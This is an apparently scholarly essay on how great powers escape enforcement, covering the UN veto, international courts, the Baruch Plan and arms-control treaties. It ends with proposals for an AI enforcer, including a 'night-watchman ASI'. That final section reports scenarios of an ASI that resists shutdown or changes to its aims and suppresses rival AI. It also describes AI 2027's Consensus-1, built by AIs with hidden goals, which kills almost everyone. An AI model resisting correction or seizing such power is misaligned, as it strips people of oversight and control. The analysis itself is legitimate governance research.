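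In November 1990 the Council voted 12 to 2, with China abstaining, to authorise states to use "all necessary means" to get Iraq out of Kuwait. The states that sent troops had to keep the Council informed, but the Council had no control over how they fought. Chesterman observes that such authorisations depended on a state already being willing to lead the fighting. This suits a great power very well, because it can ask for the Council's approval when that looks likely, choose its own commanders, and stop when it likes.

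The UN mostly uses its own troops for peacekeeping rather than enforcement. In November 1956 the General Assembly created the first armed UN peacekeeping force to supervise the end of the Suez war. The force entered Egypt with the government's consent, and in May 1967 Egypt asked it to leave. The force complied, and Israel and its Arab neighbours were at war less than three weeks later. Later peacekeepers have sometimes been authorised to use force, mainly to protect civilians or defend their mandate. The UN has never given them the job of defeating a great power's army, and no permanent member would have let the Council do so.

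### Ways round the veto

Once the Soviet Union returned to the Security Council, the United States needed another way to get UN support for the war in Korea. On 3 November 1950 the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to 5. It lets the Assembly recommend collective measures if a veto keeps the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. For a breach of the peace or aggression, these measures can include armed force. The resolution also asked every member to keep some units trained and ready for the UN, because members had never agreed on the forces they would provide under Article 43. Few governments set any troops aside.

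In the autumn of 1956, the new procedure was tested twice within a week. Britain and France vetoed action over their attack on Egypt, and the Soviet Union vetoed a demand that it stop its intervention in Hungary. Both cases went to the Assembly, which called for a ceasefire in Egypt and a Soviet withdrawal from Hungary. Britain and France stopped, but the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolt. The difference was that the United States was also refusing to support the pound while Britain was running out of reserves. No country could put comparable pressure on Moscow without consequences it was unwilling to accept.

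The United States liked this procedure while it had a majority. Geib recounts that in 1947 George Marshall, then secretary of state, had also offered to give up the veto over peaceful settlement and the admission of new members. Washington did not offer to give it up over enforcement, except in a failed 1946 proposal to lift the veto for punishing violations of atomic weapons controls. Decolonisation then brought in dozens of members that did not vote with the United States. The United States cast its first veto in March 1970 and has used the veto more than any other member since.

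The latest reform is more modest. In April 2022 the Assembly decided, without a vote, to debate every veto and let the member that cast it speak first. The United States, Britain and France co-sponsored the resolution. The debate makes a veto more embarrassing, and a government with a weak case may sometimes prefer to abstain. But members still cast vetoes, as Russia and China did on the Iran draft in September 2026, knowing that a debate would follow.

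Russia and the United States have cast more than three-quarters of all vetoes. Britain and France have cast none since 1989, perhaps because they are more restrained in principle, or perhaps because they can usually rely on an American veto and don't want to draw attention to how much power they still have in the Council.

### Courts that judge wars

A court seems easier to accept than an army because it can't invade anyone. The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. One way to consent is to make a standing declaration accepting cases from any other state that has done the same. Roughly 75 countries have a declaration in force, but Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them.

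Britain's declaration excludes disputes with current or former members of the Commonwealth, and disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four permanent members also take part. Britain tightened the nuclear exclusion in 2017, a few months after the Marshall Islands' case against it failed on the casting vote of the Court's president. A state must give Britain six months' notice before suing, and Britain can change its exceptions with immediate effect, so it has time to exclude the case.

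A smaller exception has already protected Britain in a case about war. Yugoslavia accepted the Court's jurisdiction in April 1999, while NATO was bombing it, and sued ten NATO countries a few days later. Britain's declaration did not cover states that had accepted jurisdiction within the previous twelve months. The Court refused to order a halt to the bombing and never ruled on whether it was legal.

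France accepted the Court's jurisdiction except in matters of national defence. It withdrew its acceptance in January 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has ever accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The People's Republic of China withdrew the previous Chinese government's acceptance.

The United States accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in 1946. At Connally's insistence, it excluded disputes within its domestic jurisdiction "as determined by the United States of America", which let it block a case by declaring the dispute domestic. On 6 April 1984, the Reagan administration learned that Nicaragua was about to sue over American support for the Contras, the rebels fighting its government, and announced that the acceptance no longer covered disputes with Central American countries. Nicaragua filed its case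 three days later. The Court held that the United States was still bound because its declaration required six months' notice of any withdrawal.

The United States withdrew from the case in January 1985 and in October gave notice that it was ending its acceptance of the court's compulsory jurisdiction altogether. On 27 June 1986 the judges rejected its claim of collective self-defence by 12 votes to 3. They found that it had used force unlawfully, including by mining Nicaragua's harbours, and owed compensation. Two days earlier, the House of Representatives had voted to give the Contras another $100 million. Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance with the judgment, and the United States vetoed two draft resolutions. A new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim for compensation in 1991, while seeking American aid.

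The 1986 case showed that an outside court could rule clearly on a great power's use of force, including on disputed facts. Until then, a sceptic could have argued that judges were incapable of this. The United States objected to the judges' authority and to some of their reasoning, but it never proposed another judge that it would accept.

Some treaties let states take particular disputes to the Court without a general declaration. In February 2022 Ukraine sued Russia under the Genocide Convention, because Russia had justified its invasion partly by alleging genocide. In March the Court voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its military operations, and Russia ignored the order. In 2024 the Court decided that the treaty did not give it jurisdiction over the invasion itself. The United States has responded to such cases by leaving the treaties. In 2018 it withdrew from a friendship treaty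 with Iran on the day the Court ruled against it under that treaty.

### A crime that does not cover the great powers

The International Criminal Court tries individuals, so it could in principle punish a leader for starting a war even if nobody could stop it. Its members defined the crime of aggression at Kampala in 2010. The definition covers people who control a state's political or military action and use that control for an attack that is a "manifest violation" of the UN Charter. The Court gained the power to try the crime in July 2018.

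The Court can try anyone who commits war crimes on a member's territory, whatever their nationality. In 2023 it issued a warrant for President Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. But for the crime of aggression, the Kampala amendments exclude nationals of countries that don't belong to the Court, including the United States, Russia and China. Britain and France belong but have not ratified the amendments, and in 2017 the members decided that this exempts their nationals too. The only remaining route is a referral by the Security Council, which any of the five permanent members can veto, so the Court cannot prosecute Putin for the invasion itself.

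In July 2025 the Court's members met in New York to review these rules. Germany, Vanuatu and several other countries proposed treating aggression like the other crimes, so that the Court could hear a case even if only the victim state had ratified. Britain and France were among the members that resisted. The members left the rules unchanged and agreed to return to the question in 2029.

Ukraine and the Council of Europe had signed an agreement two weeks earlier to create a special tribunal for aggression against Ukraine. The tribunal can't try a president, prime minister or foreign minister who is still in office. The United States, which has refused to join the Court, imposed sanctions on four of the Court's judges in June 2025. Two of them had authorised an investigation that could include American personnel in Afghanistan.

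If great powers mainly feared physical coercion, they would have little reason to work so hard to exempt themselves from these courts. The courts in The Hague have no troops, and a large country can ignore their judgments, as Russia did in 2022. The exemptions make more sense if governments also fear what others might do with a judgment. A ruling that a war is illegal makes it harder to keep allies and borrow bases, and a criminal warrant can limit where a leader travels.

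### Defect or fuse

Critics regard the veto as the defect that stops the UN from enforcing its main rule. Defenders compare it to a fuse that cuts the power when the load gets dangerous, because it stops the Council when carrying out its decision might mean war with a nuclear-armed state. Both sides can cite the Council's failure to act over Ukraine in 2022. Critics can point out that Russia kept fighting, and defenders that the Council did not order anyone to fight Russia.

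Korea is the closest thing to a test, because the Council acted there in the absence of one great power and without the government that ruled mainland China. South Korea survived, which supports the critics. But on 7 October 1950 the General Assembly, where no country had a veto, endorsed steps to ensure stability "throughout Korea", and MacArthur's forces pushed north towards the Chinese border. China sent in hundreds of thousands of troops and fought the UN force until 1953. An effective Chinese veto might have kept the UN from endorsing the advance. It probably would not have stopped the Americans, because Truman had already committed air and naval forces in June, hours before the Council recommended military help.

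That doubt applies to the fuse argument generally. The veto controls what the Council does, and a great power that wants to fight another doesn't need the Council. Even without the veto, the Council could not have ordered unwilling members to fight the Soviet Union over Hungary, because they had never signed the Article 43 agreements. The veto has mostly guarded against wars that the Council could not have ordered its members to fight.

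A better defence of the veto is that the great powers would not have joined, or stayed, without it. The United States never joined the League. Japan, Germany and Italy left, and the League expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for attacking Finland, which still lost territory. None of the five permanent members has ever left the UN. Soviet delegates at San Francisco objected to wording that would have criticised a member for withdrawing, so withdrawal was a real possibility. Keeping the great powers in is useful even during a war, because the Council can still agree on other things. But their staying doesn't show that they needed a veto this broad.

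Cai suggests that deadlock may also prevent measures that violate the Charter or turn out badly. For example, the likelihood of a French or Russian veto helped keep the Council from explicitly approving the invasion of Iraq, which turned out to be a disaster. But the invasion went ahead anyway, so the veto could only keep the UN from endorsing it.

Both of these defences, and the fuse argument, support a narrower veto than the one that exists. Ordering military action against Russia is obviously dangerous, but letting experts report on sanctions against Iran, or passing the many resolutions on Israel that the United States has vetoed, carries very little risk of a great-power war. The sponsors argued in 1945 that even an investigation could begin a chain of events leading to enforcement. Since then, the General Assembly has condemned Russia's invasion several times and called for it to withdraw,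 without drawing another great power into the fighting. This is only partial evidence, since the Assembly can't issue orders, but it suggests that condemning a great power is much safer than the sponsors claimed.

In 2013 the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, proposed that the five permanent members voluntarily give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity. Britain has since accepted a similar pledge, but the United States, Russia and China have not. Fabius's plan made an exception for cases where a permanent member's vital national interests were at stake, and presumably each member would decide for itself when they were.

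## Limits on weapons that great powers rejected and accepted

In June 1946, a year after the great powers secured their veto at San Francisco, the United States proposed that they give it up for atomic weapons. Under the Baruch Plan, an international agency would have run the dangerous parts of every country's atomic industry, and no permanent member could have vetoed punishment for violations. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Though limited to one technology, the proposal is the closest precedent for an enforcer with authority over the great powers.

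### The American plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to control atomic energy. Its members were the eleven countries then on the Security Council and Canada. In Washington, a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked a group of consultants to design a system of control. The consultants included David Lilienthal, who had run a federal power agency, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the bomb.

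Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the Acheson-Lilienthal report the most detailed American proposal of the period. The consultants who wrote it assumed that inspection alone would fail. If countries ran their own plants, inspectors would have to work out whether each one was secretly serving a bomb programme. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and do all nuclear work that had military uses. Any national plant doing such work would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

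The consultants also planned for the Authority's possible collapse. It would spread its reactors and other plants among many countries, so that if governments seized the plants on their territory, none would start far ahead of the others. The consultants were less careful about punishment. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have relied on transparency and cooperation instead of immediate penalties.

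President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies and added penalties. In his speech of 14 June, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its work. He estimated that a country that seized a plant might build a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate. He said "there must be no veto" to protect a country that broke its promise.

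Baruch did not say who would carry out the punishment. The UN had no army, and talks about creating one soon failed. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, so the Soviet Union could reasonably assume that any serious punishment would be an American attack with UN approval.

The veto clause was government policy, not just Baruch's idea. Asked about the plan at a press conference, Truman endorsed "all the provisions which are in it", according to The American Presidency Project. Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that other delegates applauded the speech but complained in private that the clause was "unrealistic".

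### Which side would go first

Baruch proposed introducing control in stages. Early on, the Authority would find out how much uranium each country had. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to reveal its mines while the United States was still adding to its arsenal.

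Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, objected to this order of steps. He wrote that the Soviet Union could bargain only with what the United States did not know about its scientific progress and its uranium. The plan asked it to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have quit partway through after giving up very little.

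Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a counter-proposal on 19 June that reversed the order. States would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months of its entry into force. Only then would they consider how to verify compliance, according to OSTI's *international control*, a history published by the US Department of Energy. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would still apply. The United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

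Whichever side went first would have been exposed if the other stopped halfway. Smaller steps would have helped, but the two sides were giving up different kinds of things. The United States could have rebuilt destroyed bombs because it would have kept its engineers and their knowledge, while the Soviet Union could never have made the location of a mine secret again.

The Soviet position later softened, at least on paper. In October, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, warned that the position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union would have kept its veto.

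At the end of December 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a text held by the National Library of New Zealand, the report barred governments from obstructing control or inspection by veto "or otherwise". But the Commission could only make recommendations, and the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. The Council asked for a second report in March 1947 and never adopted the plan.

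### Why the plan failed

Baruch treated the veto as the main obstacle. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it hardly mattered. Wallace argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they liked, including by declaring war, and no voting rule would stop them. He was right that a voting rule couldn't prevent war, but a vote could still give a war legal cover or impose lesser penalties, and the Soviet Union expected to lose most votes. Skobel'tsyn thought any controlling body would probably be American in practice.

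The first detailed attack on the plan in the Soviet press focused on its stages rather than the veto. *Pravda* asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the process. This suggests that a compromise on the veto would not have been enough.

Inspection was a harder problem, because any system open enough to reassure the Americans would also have given them a list of Soviet targets. The Soviets had some reason to fear this, since several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. But the Americans were right to want more information, as the Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most of their intelligence officials. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine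 any monitoring that would have satisfied one government without looking like a mortal threat to the other.

The American monopoly made Washington less willing to compromise. Its army was shrinking, and officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Many also expected to keep the monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to catch up. Two government scientists, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up within four years, which was much closer to the truth. In the bargaining model, a state has the most to gain from a freeze when it expects to decline, but many American leaders didn't realize that their advantage would soon shrink.

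Stalin may have made all this irrelevant, because he began a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". The second remark suggests that the Soviet decision was partly a response to the American monopoly. Stalin might have wanted a bomb anyway, but he never had to choose between a bomb and an agreement that the Americans would clearly keep.

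Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. By mid-1946 American officials had lost whatever hope they had, and both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Better procedures would probably not have saved the plan. It might have needed something like Stalin's death in 1945 and a more accommodating successor, or two superpowers of roughly equal strength. The dispute over the veto looks like the least important cause, since settling it would have left the disputes over inspection and the order of steps unresolved.

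One failure is weak evidence, though, and historians know less about Soviet thinking than about American thinking. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that people who study the control of AI still tend to draw cautionary lessons from the failure. But the United States did make the offer and ten governments voted for it, and few people would have expected either a year earlier.

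### What the great powers accepted instead

By 1972 the two superpowers had thousands of nuclear weapons and had begun to limit them by treaty. A preface to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a study published that year, expressed the hope that the plan's failure would be instructive for the next round of talks. The new agreements were much less ambitious than Baruch's plan. They created no agency that owned the technology, and they left each superpower to judge the other's compliance.

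The following five treaties show how far the great powers have been willing to go:

| Treaty | Who checks | Who judges | What can follow a breach | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force 1970) | The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects states without nuclear weapons; the five nuclear powers choose what to open | The agency's board, which can report a state to the Security Council | Council sanctions, which a permanent member can veto | Three months' notice |
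| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Each side's satellites | Each side, after talks in a joint commission | Protest, countermeasures or withdrawal | Six months' notice |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1988) | Satellites and, until 2001, inspectors from the other side | Each side, after talks in a joint commission | Protest, countermeasures or withdrawal | Six months' notice |
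| New START (2011) | Satellites, exchanges of data and up to 18 inspections a year | Each side, after talks in a joint commission | Protest, countermeasures or withdrawal | Three months' notice, or by letting it expire |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | The organisation's executive council and its conference of members | Loss of rights such as voting; referral to the UN | 90 days' notice |

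The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the strictest inspections, but it mostly exempts the great powers. It recognises only five nuclear states, those that had exploded a device before 1967, and they are also the five permanent members of the Security Council. They promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but with no deadline. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, note that powerful states support this kind of arrangement more readily because it protects their lead. They add that a tenth nuclear state changes the balance of power much less than the first, so cheating by a smaller country is less dangerous to the strongest.

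The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that could shoot down incoming missiles. Each superpower could then be confident that its own missiles would get through, and had less reason to build more of them. Satellites let each side check compliance without sending inspectors into the other country, which removed part of the difficulty that had defeated the Baruch Plan. In 1983 the United States spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty. Moscow denied the violation until 1989, then admitted it and took the radar down. It did so because it wanted better relations and further arms agreements, and the United States had made the radar an obstacle to them, not because a court had ordered it to.

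Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors from each country watched the other destroy its missiles, and some lived beside a missile factory for years. Stalin would have found such inspections unthinkable, so a great power's objection to foreign inspectors can change. However, the two sides were inspecting each other and had given no outsider any power over them.

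New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. It did little to reduce what either country could do in a war, because that many warheads can still destroy any enemy.

In some respects, the Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than the others. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council belong, and none has a veto in the organisation that runs it. International inspectors watched Russia and the United States destroy their declared stockpiles, which Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, each years behind schedule. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, and only a three-quarters majority of the executive council can stop it.

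However, no state has ever demanded such an inspection. Britain did not do so in 2018, when it accused Russia of using a nerve agent to poison a former spy in Salisbury, although the organisation's laboratories confirmed what the poison was. Congress has also authorised the American president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which the Convention does not allow. In November 2023, Russia lost its seat on the executive council in a vote it had no power to veto, which was a real but mild penalty.

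### How they left

All five treaties contain nearly the same exit clause. A party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must explain what the events are, but nobody else has to agree. Governments claim the same freedom to decide for themselves about self-defence.

North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in January 2003, and the Security Council imposed sanctions after its first nuclear test. The great powers have used exit clauses against one another with fewer consequences:

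- In December 2001 the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile smaller states. The treaty ended in June 2002. The next day Russia abandoned START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.
- In February 2019 the United States gave notice that it was leaving the INF Treaty because Russia had deployed a banned missile. Russia denied this and accused the United States of violations of its own. The treaty ended that August. In August 2025 Russia said it no longer felt bound by its own promise not to deploy such missiles first.
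- In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, which has no provision for suspension. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Russia had offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty instead.

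The three treaties that applied only to Washington and Moscow have all ended, but they did limit weapons. The missile defence limits lasted 30 years, and the missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty stayed destroyed. Being able to leave easily probably also made both governments more willing to sign. A public withdrawal with six months' notice is much better for the other side than cheating, because it leaves time to respond.

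But because of these clauses, the treaties work only while both governments think staying in is worthwhile. Baruch's plan would have been harder to leave, because a country would have had to seize mines and plants owned by the Authority. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a similar monopoly over advanced AI to need less intrusive monitoring, though it might reduce national sovereignty. They mention withdrawal mainly when describing earlier treaties, and later proposals for AI agreements address it more directly.

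### A veto that restores sanctions

In 2015 the Security Council found a way to make the veto support enforcement. Iran had agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. The United States and its allies worried that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them. Under Resolution 2231, the Council would therefore vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief, so a veto would bring the sanctions back.

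Under this "snapback", any state that had joined the deal could tell the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep it. The old sanctions then returned automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the sanctions relief. No member could use a veto to stop the sanctions from returning, but any permanent member could veto the resolution that would continue the relief. Britain, France or the United States could therefore each restore the sanctions alone, even if the other fourteen members of the Council objected.

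The United States was the first to try to restore UN sanctions on Iran through the nuclear deal's automatic procedure, in August 2020. It had left the deal two years earlier, and 13 of the Security Council's 15 members replied that it had no right to use the procedure. The Council took no action, and most governments continued to treat the sanctions as lifted. The automatic procedure still depended on other states agreeing that a state had properly started it.

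Britain, France and Germany, which had not left the deal, triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it was due to expire. On 19 September the Council voted on a draft to continue the sanctions relief. It got four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, so it would have failed even without a veto. A Russian and Chinese draft to delay the sanctions by six months also got four votes, and they took effect again on 28 September.

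Russia and China said the snapback was void because the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and had not followed its procedure for disputes. The Council had no way to make the two countries enforce the sanctions. It also needed new decisions to monitor the sanctions, so Russia and China could use ordinary vetoes against the panel of experts in September 2026. The snapback had reversed the effect of the veto for one decision but not for later ones. The return of sanctions did not settle the dispute either, since the United States and Israel went to war with Iran five months later.

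Iran is not a great power and had no veto, but in principle the same method would work against a country that has one. If Russia, for example, had agreed to sanctions that would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, another permanent member could veto the suspension, and Russia could not use its own veto to stop the sanctions from returning. However, a permanent member would have to agree to this in advance, and it could refuse because its veto would no longer protect it. Russia and China accepted the procedure in 2015, but only for Iran and only for ten years.

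### Weapons with no substitute

In these treaties, great powers may have given up only what they didn't much need. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that there is no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If they are right, a limit on advanced AI would have no clear precedent, because AI has no obvious substitute.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 fits well with the claim that great powers accept limits on weapons they have little use for. Germ weapons could spread back to the army that used them, and the great powers already had nuclear weapons. British analysts said at the time that biological weapons would add a negligible amount to deterrence. The convention included no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years afterwards. In the Outer Space Treaty of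 1967, states promised not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, where they would have had little advantage over missiles on the ground. Missile defence did not work very well when the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited it in 1972, and the United States left the treaty when the technology began to look more promising.

Chemical weapons are a slightly harder case, because the Chemical Weapons Convention has real inspections. Emery-Xu and colleagues list it as a precedent for international verification, which seems to conflict with their statement that history offers no clear precedent for binding the major powers in this way. Both claims can hold if great powers had substitutes for chemical weapons, and they did. Soldiers with masks and suits can survive a gas attack, and modern conventional weapons are usually more effective against them.

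The INF Treaty is harder to dismiss, since both sides valued the missiles. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet targets within minutes, which especially worried Moscow. But the treaty let each side keep its long-range missiles and fire medium-range ones from ships and aircraft. These substitutes were imperfect but good enough for both governments.

In October 1986 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating nuclear weapons at a summit in Reykjavik. They failed to agree because Gorbachev wanted to limit the United States to laboratory research on a new missile defence system, and Reagan, who hoped the system would replace nuclear weapons, refused. The two leaders seem to have been serious, so great powers can at least consider giving up their most important weapon.

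The best counterexample may be a much older treaty, signed in Washington in 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships. Most admirals considered battleships the decisive naval weapon. The five countries scrapped dozens of finished and half-built ships and mostly stopped building new ones for ten years. They also limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons, so the treaty restricted the technology as well as the number of ships. The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships were difficult to hide.

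In 1922 few naval planners thought that cruisers, submarines or aircraft could replace a battleship. Defenders of the claim can point out that navies still had all three, and that the five countries soon began competing in large cruisers. But if any later alternative counts as a substitute, almost any successful treaty can be made to fit the claim. A fair test would use evidence of what governments believed when they signed, such as the British assessment of biological weapons.

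The naval treaty also limited battleships without abolishing them, and it kept the signatories' relative strength roughly where they were willing to leave it. New START did much the same for nuclear weapons, which have no substitute either. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that great powers have not given up a decisive weapon entirely, although they have sometimes agreed on how much of it each may have. Even these agreements lasted only while the ratio suited them. Japan had accepted three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States, but in December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the old tonnage limit.

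## Proposals for an AI that enforces peace or a treaty

Bernard Baruch demanded sure punishment for any country that broke the atomic rules, but he never said who would carry it out. People who fear a race to build superintelligence have to answer the same question, and some would give the job to an AI.

An AI enforcer is an AI system that several states authorise to detect breaches of agreed rules and to stop or punish them. Proposals differ mainly in how they answer four questions:

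- What rules does the enforcer apply?
- Who decides that a state has broken one?
- Who has the means to stop that state by force?
- Who can overrule the decision?

The UN Security Council, for comparison, decides for itself whether a state has breached the Charter, but it relies on member states for troops, and any permanent member can block it from acting.

An AI could take over all of this work or only part of it. A monitor would look for breaches and leave the response to governments. A self-restraining AI would refuse to help its own government break a treaty. A full enforcer would judge breaches itself and stop them with its own forces.

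### Earlier versions of a full enforcer

In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be an AI, a world republic or a dictatorship.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" in 2012. It would be somewhat smarter than people, have access to worldwide surveillance and command a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies until people understood them better, and then hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

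In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both countries and keep the peace between them. But the systems that design it have goals of their own, and Consensus-1 eventually kills almost everyone.

### The night-watchman ASI

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a 2025 post by a researcher in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), is a more hopeful and more detailed proposal. The researcher developed it during a week at Forethought, a research organisation that has not endorsed it, and later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had considered a very similar idea in 2022.

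The name comes from "night-watchman state", a term the German socialist Ferdinand Lassalle coined in 1862 to mock liberals who wanted the government to do little more than guard property. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick defended such a state. He imagined people without a government paying private agencies to protect them. One agency would come to dominate an area, and would stop people who had not joined it from punishing its clients by methods it considered unreliable. Nozick thought the agency would owe these people compensation, and could provide this by protecting them too. The result would be a minimal state that protects people from violence, theft and fraud.

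A night-watchman ASI would do a similar job among countries. Great powers resemble Nozick's independents because they judge their own disputes and enforce their own claims. But Nozick's state grows out of a market without anyone planning it, whereas a leading country or a coalition would build the night watchman on purpose.

The night watchman proposal is meant for a world in which the United States and China are racing to build ASI. People expect ASI within a year or two, and humans still make most important decisions. Researchers have largely solved alignment, but a country that is falling behind might still start a war to keep its rival from gaining a decisive advantage. This would be a preventive war as in Powell's model, with a very large shift in power. The night watchman could be the centrepiece of a treaty that ended the race.

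The night watchman's main duty would be to prevent invasions and large catastrophes, such as a genocide or a terrorist releasing a virus. It would leave ordinary murders to national governments. It would also stop anyone from building a comparable ASI that might oppose it, either by blocking the training or by auditing the system. Because countries might resent that limit, the night watchman would keep improving itself so that it could safely allow more capable AI elsewhere. Under the proposal, it could earn the resources for this by taking part in the world economy.

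The night watchman would also resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures agreed in advance. It would prevent extortion in negotiations, as well as forms of permanent rule such as AI-enforced authoritarianism. It would stop countries from claiming distant parts of space too early. The author compares such claims to an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England traded parts of Canada for the rest of the galaxy, a treaty nobody should honour today. These duties are much harder to define than a ban on invasion. A government that signed up for protection from attack would also be letting the ASI judge how it negotiates, and perhaps how it governs.

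### How it would stop an invasion

If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the night watchman would tell the Russian government that it had noticed, and that the invasion would fail because the night watchman was far more powerful than Russia. The author expects Russia would then back down. If it didn't, the night watchman would destroy Russia's weapons without injuring people, though the author does not explain how. The governments that built the night watchman might have to supply its first forces.

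The warning should work if Russia believes it. In the bargaining example, war was worth 60 to A because A had a 0.7 chance of winning. If A had no chance of winning, war would be worth −10 to it, and it would prefer any peaceful split.

The night watchman would have to watch the world closely enough to see threats coming. An invasion is easy to spot because armies are hard to hide, but a small group making a virus is harder to detect. One commenter on the post suggests that AI inspectors would have an advantage over human ones because their operators could erase everything an inspector had learned except its official report. A human inspector would remember any military secrets they saw. Another commenter replies that governments would still have trouble believing that the searches were only for bioweapons.

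### Who would control it

Before anyone built the night watchman, the major powers would agree on a written specification of its duties. They would settle foreseeable disputes in that document. The author accepts, with regret, that this might mean an exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Each power would then need to see enough of the training to be confident that the AI had learned the agreed specification and had no hidden loyalties. The author isn't sure this much transparency is possible, but thinks it reasonable to hope for something about half as good.

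Some disputes would concern cases nobody had foreseen. A panel of people, possibly with AI advisers, could settle them as a court does. Or the ASI could settle them itself, either by predicting what a particular panel would decide or by working out a fair bargain among the world powers, weighted by their strength. This weighting would favour strong states, much as the enforced 70/30 split did, and the ASI would have to keep measuring each state's strength.

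The major powers could change the night watchman's duties or retire it, but only by consensus. A single power could therefore block a change but, unlike a permanent member of the Security Council, could not veto action against itself. This is closer to the snapback on Iran, where one state's refusal was enough to restore the sanctions. The author does not want the rules to name the United States or China, because either might be unimportant in a hundred years, and has not worked out how to decide which countries count as major powers. If countries later chose freely to form a world government, the night watchman would let them.

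One commenter doubted that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort. The proposal includes several variants for a world with less trust or different technology.

If the United States and China could not trust a single system, each could build its own. The Chinese night watchman might oversee the United States and its allies, while the American one oversaw everyone else, including China. The proposal leaves open what would happen if the two systems disagreed, for example if the American system tried to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese system tried to stop the American one.

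Governments could also divide the work by function, with one system deciding what to do, a second checking that the decision is within the rules, and a third carrying it out. If countries refused to give the night watchman any forces, it could try to prevent wars through diplomacy alone. Governments could ignore it, as they can ignore a human mediator, though a superintelligent mediator might be much more persuasive.

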